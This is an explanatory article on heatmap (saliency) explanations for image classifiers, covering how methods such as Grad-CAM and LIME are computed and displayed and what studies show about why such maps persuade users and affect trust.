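# Why heatmap explanations convince users, and what that does to trust in AI models

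## What does a heatmap explanation show?

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image or a passage of text. It marks the parts that, according to some calculation, influenced a machine-learning model's output. Researchers also call it a "saliency map" or an "attribution map". Heatmaps belong to explainable AI, a field that developed because nobody can read modern image-recognition systems like a set of rules. These systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers.

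*Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a tutorial for the Keras programming library, gives a typical example. It runs a photograph of an African elephant through a network trained to sort pictures into categories, and the network returns the label "African elephant" with a score of 9.86. A label and a number give a user little to inspect, so the tutorial's code then overlays the photograph with translucent colours, from blue where the calculated importance is lowest to red where it is highest. A user would naturally conclude that the red area produced the label, but how far that is true depends on how the importance was calculated.

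Developers see such maps when they debug a model, and readers of research papers see them as evidence that a model works sensibly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, 36 of which used one heatmap method, Grad-CAM. Some doctors see heatmaps in their work. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who use AI on chest X-rays every day, and with 10 AI experts. One radiologist named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most useful things the system displays.

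### Four ways to compute a heatmap

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each of its categories. A heatmap method gives each pixel or region a number for one of those categories. A photograph of a cat and a dog can therefore have two quite different heatmaps, one for each animal.

**Input gradients.** The simplest method asks how much the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel at once with a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so they ignored the sign of each gradient and kept the largest:

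$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S$ is the score for the chosen category and $I_{ijk}$ is the value of colour $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Because the sign is gone, a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. A more fundamental problem is that a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, and an input can matter a great deal even when a tiny change to it barely affects the score.

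**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated that difficulty with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and blend it step by step into the real one, collecting gradients on the way:

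$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input moves by 2, so their product is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the values over all pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. Averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 steps along the path usually brings the sum within 5% of that difference.

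If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph gets a value of zero however the network uses it, because the pixel is the same as the baseline. Two methods can also produce values that add up correctly but divide the credit differently. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input, while a method from economics splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves thought that preferring one answer over the other was somewhat subjective.

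**Grad-CAM.** The most popular method in medical imaging works inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, passes a picture through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in a late layer produces a feature map: a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last of these layers and gave every feature map $A^k$ a weight, namely the average gradient of the class score $y$ over all $Z$ cells of the grid:

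$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

To compute the heatmap $L$, software takes the weighted sum of the feature maps and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. It then stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph, which produces the smooth blobs of colour. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so 196 numbers covered the whole picture.

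A toy case shows what ReLU does. Suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each, with weights 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner counts for the class and the bottom right corner counts against it. If the network's score were the sum of these weighted values, the bottom right corner would halve it, from 2 to 1. The viewer sees one hot corner and three cold ones, and can't tell the corner that lowered the score from the two that had no effect.

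Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because negative cells tend to belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes spilled over onto those objects and located the intended one less well. They also offered a companion map with the gradients reversed, which would highlight only the bottom right corner in the toy case. Methods that keep the sign can show positive and negative evidence in one picture, which an ordinary Grad-CAM overlay cannot do. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, with positive values in green and negative ones in red. The rims of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative.

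Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and don't produce the feature maps that convolutional networks do. Developers adapt Grad-CAM to them by arranging the patches' internal values back into a grid. Adapting methods this way can be risky. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

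**LIME**, the fourth method, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greyed out random selections of them, and recorded the model's output for each altered picture. They then fitted a simple formula to the results, which gives each patch one weight and approximates the output as the sum of the visible patches' weights. Altered pictures closer to the original count for more in the fit. The heatmap shows the patches with the largest positive weights.

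In one LIME example, Google's Inception network labelled a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. The patches LIME highlighted for that label covered the fretboard, which made the mistake look reasonable because both kinds of guitar have one. LIME works on any model, but the user chooses how to divide the picture into patches, and that choice affects the heatmap. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) ran LIME twice on the same model and the same picture of a cereal grain. They divided the picture differently each time and got two different heatmaps.

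### From numbers to colours

Each of these methods produces a grid of numbers, and somebody has to decide how to turn those numbers into colours. The Keras tutorial follows common practice by setting negative values to zero, dividing the map by its largest value, and applying a palette called "jet" that runs from blue through green and yellow to red. The largest value in every map therefore becomes 1 and is shown in red.

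In the toy case, the code divides the peak value of 2 by itself, so it becomes 1 and turns red. If both weights had been a hundred times smaller, the peak would have been 0.02, but it would still have become 1 and the heatmap would have looked identical. The same thing happens in the tutorial's examples. The elephant scored 9.86. In a second photograph, of a dog and a cat, the top label, "chow" (a breed of dog), scored 4.61, and the next, "Egyptian cat", scored 4.38. All three heatmaps reach the same red, so the colours don't show whether the evidence behind them was equally strong.

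Other software also rescales each map to its own range. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts each map's minimum and divides by the maximum of what remains. MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, rescales each map and, by default, inverts it, so that the largest value becomes 0. A developer who missed this in the documentation and applied a palette running from blue for low values to red for high ones would color the strongest evidence blue.

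Tětková and colleagues pointed out that when each map is scaled separately, the peaks of two maps get the same shade even if their magnitudes differ drastically. The effect is worst when an image contains little of what the map is meant to mark. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) compared ways of scaling maps that mark a chosen concept in an image, and found that scaling each image's map separately substantially raised the activation on images that did not contain the concept. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a different distortion, in which a few extreme values use up most of the palette and everything else looks about equally important.

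A fairly easy remedy is to scale maps by a shared value, so that a weak map looks weak. Tětková and colleagues used the 99th percentile across a whole set of maps, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) likewise uses percentiles from a collection of images. But this requires choosing a reference collection, whereas dividing by the map's own maximum takes one line of code and always yields a vivid picture.

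### What the colours leave out

Even a correctly computed and accurately coloured heatmap shows only where the model detected something. It does not show what the model detected or how the model used it.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM could locate the cat in a picture, but the map didn't make clear why the network had labelled it "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. When they combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained method, the map also showed the cat's stripes. This helps when the relevant detail is in a particular part of the image, but some properties belong to the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the entire photograph.

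A heatmap also doesn't show how the model combines the features it finds. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their method doesn't address the interactions between input features or the logic the network uses. If a network needs both a beak and a wing to classify an image as a bird, a heatmap may colour both, but it would look the same if either one were enough.

Viewers infer for themselves what a heatmap leaves out, sometimes correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine, and found that the heatmaps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The heatmaps gave them good reason to suspect this but could not establish it alone, since a face also shows age, expression and perhaps the edge of a surgical cap. Further work made the conclusion convincing. They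 counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

An AI expert in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study thought that radiologists do not expect to understand the whole model, "but they need to know why it flags something". Another said that a heatmap shows what the AI is looking at. A heatmap can show this, but it cannot show why the AI flagged something.

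### Four meanings of a good heatmap

Whether a heatmap is "good" can mean at least four things, and much confusion in this field comes from measuring one and reporting another.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the model used. *Plausibility* is how well the heatmap matches what a person would expect or find reasonable. *Perceived quality* is how highly users rate an explanation, for instance on a satisfaction scale. *Usefulness* is how much the explanation helps people with tasks such as predicting the model's output or catching its errors.

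Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students said they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the snowy background, only 3 still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

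A heatmap that highlights the snow has low plausibility, because snow is not a sensible way to recognise a wolf. It is still faithful, because the classifier used the background, and it was useful, because it helped the students find the fault. Nobody asked the students to rate the maps, so the perceived quality is unknown. They might have given low ratings because the explanation missed the animal, or high ones because it revealed the fault.

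A different map for the same classifier might put the red on the animal's face. That map would be plausible, and users would probably like it, but it would be unfaithful and would mislead anyone deciding whether to deploy the model.

The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. The participants were also students trained to be wary of accidental correlations, so they are not typical users. The experiment still illustrates how the four terms differ, because the illustration does not depend on the exact numbers.

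Published evaluations often test only whether heatmaps look plausible. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images the model had classified correctly. The scores measure agreement with clinicians' expectations, and Al-Hammad and colleagues warn that a heatmap that looks anatomically reasonable may not identify the information that drove the model's output.

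In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at three or more on a five-point scale, and six rated it lower. These ratings are opinions, so they measure perceived quality. Measuring usefulness itself requires giving people a task and counting their right answers. One such task is *forward prediction*, in which people predict what the model will output.

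Researchers have to check a heatmap's faithfulness against the model. Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of each image, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmap. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM (1 would be perfect agreement), which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for an older gradient method. Other researchers alter the model to see whether the heatmap changes, or propose automatic scores to replace tests with users. Studies with people often include an *uninformative heatmap*, made without reference to the model and shown as a placebo. If participants respond to it as they do to the real heatmap, the real heatmap's content cannot explain their response.

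### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Trust* is a user's attitude towards a model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the user does with the model's output, such as accepting it or moving an estimate towards it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong say that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, a radiologist may distrust a system but still follow it at the end of a long shift. The wolf experiment measured the students' trust but not their reliance, because they made no decisions with the classifier's help.

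*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. One experienced radiologist in the Thai interviews believed that newly graduated doctors are more likely to trust the AI's output without question, which would mean accepting its errors too.

Counting how often people agree with a model can mislead. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and two users each accept 80 of its answers. The first accepts all the correct answers and rejects all 20 errors. The second accepts 64 correct answers and 16 errors, which is what accepting 80% of answers at random would produce on average. Both users agree with the model equally often, but their rates of over-reliance, meaning the share of the model's errors they accept, are 0% and 80%. If a heatmap made the first user behave like the second, the agreement rate would not change.

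## Why do heatmaps look convincing?

Most users have no way to check a heatmap against the model, so they decide how far to believe it by comparing the picture with what they already know. Researchers have suggested at least five reasons why people tend to believe heatmaps, but the evidence for these reasons is very uneven. Some of it comes from experiments in which people judged coloured overlays on images. The rest comes from studies of other subjects, including requests to jump the queue at a photocopier and news stories about brain scans.

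### The heatmap lands where the viewer would have looked

A person deciding whether a photograph shows a dog looks at the ears, the eyes and the snout. If the red patch covers those parts, the model seems to have used the same evidence as the person, so it is natural to conclude that the model can recognise dogs. The person has then drawn a conclusion about the model after checking only whether the heatmap is plausible.

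*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 60 students and a fake program that supposedly told cats from dogs. The researchers chose the labels themselves, so that either 95% or 70% were right, and drew the explanations by hand as transparent red boxes. "Strong" boxes covered features that people use to recognise the animal, such as its eyes, ears or paws. "Weak" boxes covered the background or a nondescript patch of fur. Fourteen people rated the boxes in advance, and the researchers redrew or dropped any box that too few raters had placed in the intended group. Each student then saw either strong boxes, weak boxes or no boxes.

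Each student reviewed 40 labelled pictures. The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the program would get each one right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. The students who had seen weak boxes expected fewer correct answers on the new pictures than either of the other groups, although the program had performed equally well for all groups at each accuracy level. The type of box accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in these expectations. It had a smaller effect on the percentage estimates, where the weak-box group differed reliably only from the students who had seen no boxes.

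Students who saw strong boxes judged the program about as accurate as students who saw none. The experiment therefore supports only half of the proposed mechanism, since highlights in strange places lowered people's opinion of the program but sensible ones did not raise it. There were only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and box type, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Because anyone can tell a cat from a dog, the students could also count the errors themselves and hardly needed the boxes. Those with boxes had to rate how well each one explained the answer, which probably made them study the boxes more closely than ordinary users would.

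Because there was no model behind the boxes, neither kind could be more faithful than the other. The students were responding to plausibility alone.

A lopsided response like theirs is roughly what sound reasoning would produce. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its heatmaps land on the object in 90% of the cases it gets right and 70% of the cases it gets wrong. (These numbers are invented.) When the heatmap lands on the object, a viewer's confidence in the prediction should rise from 80% to 84%:

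$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{on the object}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.84$$

When the heatmap misses the object, a viewer's confidence in the model's answer should fall to 57%. A heatmap that highlights the object is weak evidence that the answer is right, because this often happens when the model is wrong too, as in the LIME example of the mislabelled guitar. Viewers will trust the answer too much if they assume the model is rarely wrong when the heatmap highlights the object.

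Viewers can't simply stop comparing the heatmap with their own expectations, though. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates three things a person might want to know: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. An explanation is derived from the model, so it can teach people about the model's answers, but it can't by itself reveal the correct ones. To spot a mistake, viewers also need some knowledge of the task, such as where the prostate lies in a scan. In experiments where the researchers controlled the supposed model's output, people were more likely to agree with a predicted label when the explanation fitted their intuitions. They were also more likely to agree when the researchers had set up the task so that intuition was no help. The expectations that help viewers catch some mistakes will therefore also lead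 them to accept others that come with a plausible explanation.

### Any explanation may suggest competence

People who give reasons have usually thought about what they are doing. Users may assume the same of a program that offers an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. If they do, a heatmap could increase their trust in the model almost regardless of what it highlights.

In a classic experiment at a university library, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*) asked 120 people who were about to use a copier to let the experimenter go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, and the rest heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody who wants to use a copier. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60%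 agreed to the bare request, 93% agreed after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a familiar script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without paying attention to what the reason was.

Fifteen people heard the bare request for a small favour and fifteen heard the empty reason, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. For a large favour, where the experimenter had more pages than the other person, the difference disappeared: 24% agreed with no reason, 24% with the empty one and 42% with the real one. People apparently paid attention to the reason once the favour was a bigger imposition. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) used the same set-up to test whether such behaviour is automatic. In one of its four studies, with 82 people, compliance depended on the information given with the request, so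 these people must have taken in at least some of it.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a note that the app needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

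Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had read placebic explanations and all ten who had read real ones. More people felt that they had understood how the app processed the data after reading placebic explanations (eight) than after reading real ones (six) or none (two). The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the scenario made clear that salad was the mother's least favourite food. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

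Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and reported counts without running statistical tests. Their placebic text also had some content. At the meal choice, participants read that the recommended dish would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This is a poor argument, but it still makes a claim about the outcome, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Some of the effect may have come from that claim rather than from the mere presence of an explanation.

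Other results suggest the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning songs in the Eurovision Song Contest from losing ones with the help of an AI. Some participants received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had little faithfulness. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. Participants tended to stay with their own intuitive choices. Nourani and colleagues' experiment also counts against the theory that any explanation suggests competence, because the boxes on the background damaged the program's reputation.

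The studies differed in how much the users could check. Nourani's students had watched the program give 40 answers and knew which were wrong. The people with the nutrition app couldn't find out whether the diet would work, so the explanation was one of the few things they could go on. Perhaps the mere presence of an explanation matters mainly when users can't judge the output for themselves. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it, and Eiband and colleagues used sentences rather than pictures.

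### People overrate what they have understood

Most people think they know how a zip works until they are asked to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale of shallow, partial and deep understanding and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

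Rozenblit and Keil thought that the illusion arises partly because people who can name the visible parts of a device feel that they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related mistake, in which people asked how a device works answer the easier question of what it does or how to operate it. A heatmap seems well suited to producing both mistakes. It highlights parts of an image that the viewer can name, such as the trunk and the tusks, but doesn't show how the network turned those pixels into the label "African elephant". The viewer may fill in the missing steps without noticing.

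Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in users of explainable AI. They asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 people online to play private lenders. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The researchers shaded the cells like a heatmap, with red for values that had raised the estimate, blue for values that had lowered it, and stronger colour for larger effects. In one request, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

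Participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale at several stages. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the features' exact effects and possible interactions.

| When participants rated themselves | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | (not asked) |
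| After exploring the shaded table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Most of the test was forward prediction, in which participants saw a loan request and chose the range they thought the model's estimate would fall in. They averaged 2.66 correct answers online and 2.85 in the supervised sessions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They may have learned something from the shaded table, but much less than they believed. By the end, 72% of the online participants had lowered the rating they gave after exploring the table, and the average rating was lower than before they saw any explanation.

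Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence when they tried to write an explanation, and so did the supervised participants in this study. For the online participants, writing made no significant difference, and ratings fell only when people saw their scores. Almost anyone would lower their rating on learning that they had got fewer than three questions out of eight right. The fall shows that the earlier ratings were too high, but not that the shading made them too high. The online participants were already confident when they had seen only predictions, and the shading added 0.42 points to their ratings.

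Later work has also raised doubts about the theory behind the illusion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that explaining one thing makes people report knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, people thought they knew less about how snow forms. Psychologists had assumed for two decades that explaining lowers people's ratings by exposing gaps in their knowledge of that subject, but this can't fully explain why ratings for unrelated subjects also fall. People may become more modest in general. If so, their overconfidence would still be real, but a low rating after a hard task would be less reliable evidence of how well somebody understood a particular model.

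People's trust in a source may also strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who regard a source as an authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. For heatmaps, this remains a conjecture. The closest evidence is Chromik and colleagues' shaded table, but every cell in that table held a readable value and displayed the exact size of its effect when the user pointed at it. A photograph with a red patch shows neither values nor effect sizes, so the viewer has more to fill in.

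### Scientific-looking pictures may persuade

A heatmap looks much like a brain scan in a newspaper, with bright patches over a familiar shape. Brain scans once had a reputation for making people believe almost anything, largely because of *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007).

In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with no picture. They rated the scientific reasoning highest in the articles with a brain image. A second experiment, with 128 students, tested whether any complex picture would have the same effect by comparing brain images with colourful maps of brain activity that were harder to recognise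 as a brain. The brain images again received higher ratings, although the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were small to medium, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

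McCabe and Castel argued that brain images convince readers because they give an abstract process a physical basis. Readers feel they are looking at thought itself, although the scanner measured changes in blood oxygen. The argument appeals to people who worry about heatmaps because a coloured overlay can look like a photograph of what the model was attending to, when somebody chose a calculation, then rescaled and coloured its output.

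Later experiments found little or no effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had trouble reproducing the original result when they tried to build on it. They then ran ten experiments on 1,971 people, using the BBC article, which had produced the largest of the original effects. When they pooled their results with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 originally. Only one of the ten experiments found a statistically significant effect, and in four, agreement was slightly lower with the image than without it.

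Michael and colleagues also repeated a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and others, in which irrelevant neuroscience in the text made bad explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying. Across five replications and the original study, the neuroscience wording raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the confidence interval excluded zero. In 2013, the psychologists Hook and Farah similarly thought that neuroscience may have special persuasive power but that this power need not come from brain images, as Munoz reported for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The radio station KNKX (2013) described experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues in which brain images did have an effect under some conditions, and suggested that the images may work when they are prominent and people have no better way to judge the research.

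Heatmaps may be persuasive even though brain images turned out not to be, a result that largely undermines the best-known reason for expecting heatmaps to persuade just by looking scientific. Michael and colleagues speculated that a picture of the frontal lobes helps readers who don't know where the frontal lobes are no more than an ink blot would. Pictures help people when they connect with something they already know. A heatmap on a photograph of an elephant does this, because the viewer recognises the elephant and sees at once which part is red. If the speculation is right, any persuasive power of a heatmap would come from the familiar object underneath and not from its scientific appearance, which again points to the match with the viewer's expectations.

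### Colour, size and smoothness shape the judgement

Whether a heatmap seems to match an object depends partly on how it is drawn. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) studied this with real Grad-CAM maps from a standard image classifier. Ninety people took part, about half of them college students. Thirty saw ordinary heatmaps, in colours from dark through red to bright yellow. Another thirty saw contour lines in the same colours, like those on a hiking map. The other thirty saw a mask, which shows only the parts of the image that score above a threshold.

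Each participant saw 60 images. Each image was shown with the object outlined, alongside nine versions of a single Grad-CAM map that differed only in display settings such as the threshold. Participants picked all the versions they thought faithfully captured the object, or none. Most of the maps fitted badly, because the researchers wanted cases on which people might disagree. In one type, the hot area covered at least three quarters of the object, but at least three quarters of the hot area lay outside it. In another, the hot area lay mostly inside the object but covered no more than a quarter of it.

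People were more lenient towards maps that spilled over the object's edges than towards maps that were too small, accepting on average 3.59 of the nine versions against 2.41. The instructions did not ask for this leniency, since they told people to consider both whether the colour covered the object and whether it stayed within it. People were also more lenient when the display had gradations of colour. For maps that spilled over, they accepted 3.90 versions as heatmaps and 4.24 as contours, but only 2.63 as masks. Zhao and colleagues think that viewers of a heatmap discount the dimmer regions. One map had two bright areas on a polar bear's upper and lower body, with a dark gap at the waist and a faint glow around the animal. A participant who saw it as a heatmap accepted six versions, apparently ignoring the glow and forgiving the gap, while a participant who saw masks accepted three.

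This leniency favours Grad-CAM, because people tend to accept its broad, soft blobs as long as they include the object. People also accepted more versions when the object had a complicated outline, and fewer when the map's values were scattered in a complicated pattern, especially if the map also spilled beyond the object. The lowest value that the display coloured in strongly influenced what people accepted, and a developer can change that setting without changing the model or the calculation. Developers already make a similar choice when they rescale each map to its own maximum.

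The study measured whether people thought a heatmap fitted an object, but did not ask what they thought of the model. Zhao and colleagues treat the judgement of fit as one step towards an opinion of the model. They illustrate the next step, which the experiment did not test, with a hypothetical picture of a beagle on a lawn. The model labels the picture "grass", but the heatmap covers the dog well enough that a viewer who has to guess the label says "beagle". The experiment also used only one heatmap palette, so it can't show whether the popular blue-to-red colours are more persuasive than others.

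### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The best-supported explanation is that heatmaps look convincing when they match what the viewer expects. Nourani and colleagues changed only the position of the highlights, and people's opinion of the program changed with it. They used red boxes, which are cruder than a real heatmap, and showed only that odd highlights lowered people's opinion, not that sensible ones raised it. However, no other experiment covered here links what an image overlay shows to a judgement about a model.

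The next cause is visual design. Zhao and colleagues used real heatmaps and a larger group of people, which makes their material the most realistic. It ranks lower only because the participants judged the picture and not the model. The two causes probably work together, since a large, smooth blob makes it easier for the viewer to find a match.

The evidence that heatmaps convince users by making them overrate their understanding is moderate. Chromik and colleagues showed that users of a heat-shaded table thought they understood a model better than they did, but did not show that the shading caused most of their overconfidence. Applying the result to photographs relies partly on analogy.

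Only analogies support the idea that any explanation suggests competence. They come from studies of spoken requests at a copying machine and a few sentences in a nutrition app, and the closest evidence from images points the other way. Showing users an uninformative heatmap would be a fair test of the idea.

The explanation with the weakest support is that people find scientific-looking pictures persuasive. It also relies on an analogy, in this case with brain images, and the effect found for those nearly vanished when other researchers tried to repeat it.

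## Can a heatmap look right and say little about the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their wolf classifier relied on snow because they had trained it that way. Most people who see a heatmap with the snow highlighted don't know what the model relies on. The model may really be using the snow, or it may be using the animal, in which case the heatmap isn't faithful to the model. The heatmap can look identical in both cases, so nobody can tell by eye whether the model or the heatmap method needs to be improved.

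An attractive heatmap may also reveal little about the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps for networks that classify defects on wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. The maps for a small vision transformer followed the defects better than the Grad-CAM maps for two convolutional networks, but the transformer scored about 10 percentage points lower on classification. Its maps might have faithfully reflected its weaker decisions, or they might have been "merely prettier" than the others.

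### Erasing what a model has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't depend on what a viewer finds reasonable. In the first, researchers replace the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store everything it learned in training, with random numbers. The network keeps its design but can no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. If it doesn't, it can't help anyone debug the model, because it would look the same for an excellent model and a useless one.

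The researchers took Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the image. They computed new heatmaps after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining how the content of a picture relates to its label. They gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned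 diagnoses. An explanation that stayed the same after the shuffling would have nothing to do with the correct diagnosis.

They used four measures to compare the maps. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. One kept the plus and minus signs of the pixel values, and the other ignored them. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Pairs of unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

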